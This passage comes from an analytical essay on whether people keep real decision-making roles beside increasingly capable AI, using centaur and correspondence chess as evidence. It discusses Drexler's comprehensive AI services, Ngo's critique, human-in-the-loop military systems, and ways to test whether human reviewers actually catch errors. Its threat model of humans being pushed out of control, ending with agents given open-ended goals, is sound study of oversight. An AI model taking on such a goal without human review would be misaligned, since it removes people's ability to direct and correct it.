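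That advice holds even if the joint phase doesn't last, but it would help to know how long the phase will be. Chess gives a poor estimate. The phase lasted 12 years if counted from ZackS's win in 2005 to the tie of 2017, or 28 if counted from 1989, when a team of Althöfer's first outperformed two stronger programs. Both are far longer than the few years Amodei expects for programming. Progress may be faster now, but chess can't support that claim.

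The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled give some evidence that people stop helping as machines improve. But KataGo still had an exploitable fault long after it overtook the best Go players, so a person may still have something to correct in a higher-rated program. Chess also has fixed rules and outcomes that follow from known variables, whereas Black and Darken expect real conflicts to be less predictable.

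The NDU Press review reports that Kenneth Payne, who wrote *I, Warbot*, supports teams of people and machines in combat but thinks machines will be strategically naive, because they lack empathy and the imagination to transform a situation. Chess players believed something similar about long-term judgement until AlphaZero. However, chess doesn't require empathy, so it hasn't tested that part of Payne's claim. War on the Rocks, a defence publication, uses chess to predict that AI will first help soldiers train and spot mistakes, then join them as a teammate, and possibly become better than people in narrow parts of war.

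### Why a contribution of nothing is not a cost

*Cyborg Periods* describes the human contribution in the last period as "negligible to negative". A competitor gains strength by removing a person who makes the team worse. If the person makes no difference, removing them gains nothing, and a competitor with any other reason to keep them can do so without losing contests.

Even if a person adds nothing to an engine's play, it doesn't follow that giving them the final say weakens it. Correspondence players, for example, have the final say on every move, and the best of them almost never lose. As one reader of the essay pointed out, a person with an engine can't be worse than the same engine alone, because they can always play the move it suggests.

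Another reader replied that this holds only in an idealised case. If the person's advice is much worse than the AI's in 99.9% of cases, and nobody can reliably pick out the other 0.1%, a team that sometimes follows the person's advice will lose strength. The earlier calculation of overrides leads to the same conclusion. The damage comes from overriding the AI badly, and a player who rarely overrides it does little damage.

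Whether a person is worth keeping beside a machine also depends on the stakes, not only on the machine's accuracy. Suppose that Scharre's gun picks a proper target 99.9% of the time, and that firing on friendly forces does 100 times as much harm as needlessly blocking one shot. An operator who stops four out of five bad shots can block up to 8% of the good ones and still help. In chess, a person would have to be almost perfect to help an engine that accurate, because correcting an error usually gains about as much as a wrong override loses.

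Human direction can also take money that could be spent on computing. When several readers debated whether people were obsolete in chess, one argued that spending a million dollars on computing instead of on the person would get better results. Ljubicic's analysis for the 28th world correspondence championship took roughly 2,900 hours over 30 months, which would cost $58,000 at $20 an hour.

That comparison has two problems. A person who only approves the engine's moves needs a small fraction of those hours, so most of the expense comes from trying to improve on the engine, not from having the final say. Extra computing may not gain anything either, as Ozymandias found with his desktop PC in 2017. When neither people nor processors earn more points, the budget test gives no reason to prefer one over the other, only a reason to spend less.

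### The same person at three speeds

A person can also weaken the team by taking time. Suppose a person needs 20 seconds to check the engine's choice before every move, and the engine stops searching in the meantime. If losing time has the same effect as losing speed, we can estimate how much the checks weaken the team by using the Stockfish project's one-minute tests, in which 16% more speed added 21 Elo points.

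| Time per move | Share taken by the check | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 0.005% | less than 0.01 Elo points |
| 1 minute | 33% | up to 57 Elo points |
| 0.1 second | 200 times the time available | the person can't check the move |

The second figure is an upper limit because extra search time adds less strength in slower games. In the override example, a careful person gained the team about 7 Elo points. Without making any more mistakes, that person would still help overall at five days per move but could make the team up to 50 points weaker at one minute per move.

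People could avoid much of this loss by checking fewer moves. If they checked one move in ten and left the rest of the time to the engine, the loss would fall to about 5 points. They would then have to know which moves are worth checking, as Nielsen did against ZackS.

At a tenth of a second per move, a person can no longer approve each one. They could review the moves afterwards, but an hour of play would produce 36,000, which would take 200 hours to check at 20 seconds each. The person must therefore give the engine all its instructions before the game, although they may still be able to stop it during play. Scharre expects more military systems to work this way as the pace of war increases, with a person able to intervene but not required to approve each action.

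### Drexler's division between tactics and strategy

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019), then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that competition would remove people from fast decisions but not from the important ones. He described a future in which many AI systems each perform a limited task as a service and together can do almost anything. Most earlier writing on the risks of advanced AI had imagined a single agent pursuing its own goals. Drexler thought services directed by people could do everything such an agent could, and compete with it.

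He accepts that speed will favour AI control in tasks like guiding missiles and trading shares. He thinks strategic decisions are different, because they have higher stakes, less urgency and less clear criteria. An AI system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and a person can choose between them. This doesn't have to slow down the response to an emergency. American nuclear strategy took years of planning, but includes plans for immediate retaliation. Under time pressure, a leader could scan a list of good options and choose one by instinct.

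Evidence from chess supports this division. Having to report a second move weakens Stockfish in one-minute games but not when it has all the time it needs, which suggests that producing options makes fast decisions worse but barely affects slow ones.

The number of decisions also matters. Choosing a move that is 0.05 of a pawn worse than the best one hardly affects a single position. But if a person does this on all 60 moves of a game and the losses add up, they end up three pawns worse, which usually loses the game. A leader who makes a few strategic choices a year can therefore accept slightly worse options for other reasons, but someone who chooses at every step can't do so without falling far behind.

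Drexler's argument is weaker where he says people could approve strategies that allow great flexibility in extraordinary circumstances, because a more flexible strategy leaves more decisions to the AI. If competitors kept treating circumstances as extraordinary, people could keep formal control over strategy while choosing less and less of what happened. He also thought surprises requiring a faster strategic rethink would be rare, particularly for leaders with excellent AI advice, but that depends partly on how fast their rivals' systems act.

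### Does a person who always agrees direct anything?

The correspondence players who keep the final say and still draw may remain in the deciding seat only as a formality, in which case their survival under competition does little to support human direction. If a player always accepts the engine's move, the engine is playing the game, and removing the player would change nothing on the board.

Giving a person a formal role can do harm if it makes people trust a system more than they should. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* warns that placing a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security and doesn't reduce the risks by itself. The paper is about military AI, where several international proposals call for human judgement or control.

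A person who no longer approves moves can still choose the aim, limit how the machine pursues it, and decide when to stop. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, an update to his report, Drexler distinguishes between taking part in the work, guiding it, and monitoring it, and argues that people can do less of the first without giving up the other two. Alves and Cipriano describe a similar arrangement for programming, in which programmers would set the objectives, AI would propose solutions, and the programmers would remain responsible for the result. One commenter on *Cyborg Periods* thought that people who supply preferences and feedback would be very valuable even when AI does everything else better, but wasn't sure whether to call that the cyborg period or the AI period.

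Chess can't test this reply because its rules fix the aim as checkmate, and players can't choose another. The draws in correspondence chess therefore show that a person can keep making the final decisions without losing points, but they don't show how valuable that is when people disagree about what they want.

Outside chess, an organisation could test whether its reviewers are really deciding by planting bad recommendations among the AI's real ones and counting how many the reviewers reject. If a reviewer approves all 60 planted errors, their true detection rate is probably below 5%, by the same calculation that gives an upper limit on the rate of decisive games after a run of draws. This would show whether a person can catch errors, but not whether they can choose good aims, which is the harder part of the reply to test.

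### Do competitors drop whatever makes them weaker?

Engine developers can test a change over tens of thousands of games, so they notice even small losses of strength. Stockfish's developers replaced its hand-written evaluation, which people could understand, with a neural network that judged positions better but is hard to understand.

Human players stayed in centaur teams partly because nobody could measure whether they made the results worse. Centaurs were still entering tournaments against engines in 2017, and some preferred to play that way. A reader of *Cyborg Periods* suggested that people play correspondence chess for entertainment and will leave when it becomes too dull, which is a different reason from losing. A company or an army has stronger reasons than a hobbyist to remove a person who makes results worse, but often has no better way to measure that person's effect.

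Rules can also keep people in a contest, as the ICCF's do. But the PAL/CSS ban on automatic play couldn't stop operators from copying an engine's moves by hand. Rivals can agree to require a human operator and enforce that fairly easily, but they would find it much harder to check whether the operator is making the decisions.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who discussed the report with Drexler at length, expects companies to replace human decision-makers for the sake of efficiency. In *Comments on CAIS* (Drexler's "comprehensive AI services"), he imagines a chief executive who can't improve on one AI's strategic advice or another's execution of it, and sees no reason to keep that executive. Companies would then combine the separate systems into one that makes decisions and acts, possibly with an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this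 was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

In Ngo's example, a board removes a chief executive who contributes nothing. Ngo doesn't show that keeping the executive would hurt the company, although the executive's salary and delays would do so. Ngo also assumes that the executive contributes only advice, but a board might keep someone to choose between goals or to take the blame. Even if the board removes the executive, its human members still have authority over the company's aims. They lose it only when they hand over an open-ended goal and stop reviewing the results.

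Drexler gives a reason why competition might not push people out of the deciding seat. Handing over higher and higher decisions brings growing risks for shrinking benefits, unless people are very confident that an AI will choose as they would wish. He expects senior leaders to keep their authority unless someone forces them out, perhaps after they lose the trust of more powerful people. This depends on leaders seeing the risks clearly. A rival who underestimates the risks could hand over those decisions and gain a competitive advantage until something went wrong.

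Ngo also doubts that services can match a single agent for long. He argues that AI systems would be weaker if developers required every part to do something people can understand, as the replacement of Stockfish's hand-written evaluation suggests. He doesn't think people could rely on worldwide agreement to stop someone from building a stronger system without that requirement.

Drexler has since moved a little towards the critics. In an update, he grants that general agents now look easier to build than he had thought, because one language model can do many tasks. He still sees no persuasive argument that they are more valuable than systems of services, but he writes that people will probably develop them anyway. He no longer treats his original point about competitors' incentives as a good forecast of what they will do.

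The philosophers Sparrow and Henschke expect competition to take decisions away from people but leave them much of the work. They call such a team a minotaur, after the monster with a bull's head and a man's body, because the machine does the thinking. AI has improved faster than robots, so it is often easier to replace a manager than someone who handles objects. At Amazon's warehouses, software chooses which goods workers collect and directs them to the items. Many lorry drivers follow routes chosen by software while sensors monitor their driving. The only physical work in chess is entering moves, so the game shows what happens to a decision-maker but not to the rest of the team.

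They also apply this to war, particularly on land and at sea, where machines struggle with mud, buildings and repairs. They think that as fighting speeds up, commanders may even have a moral duty to hand some battlefield decisions to AI, because it would prevent friendly-fire accidents. Scharre's gun has a human operator for the same purpose. In the later *Interview with a drone expert on the future of AI warfare*, Scharre pointed to AlphaZero, which played without human help, when he described what militaries could gain from better command.

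The chess results can't show whether a person or an AI prevents more friendly-fire accidents. The answer probably depends on how much time they have. Militaries could test this in exercises by running the same engagements at several speeds, with and without requiring a person's approval, and counting wrong shots, missed threats and delays. The wargames for which Black and Darken are developing AI agents would be an inexpensive place to start.
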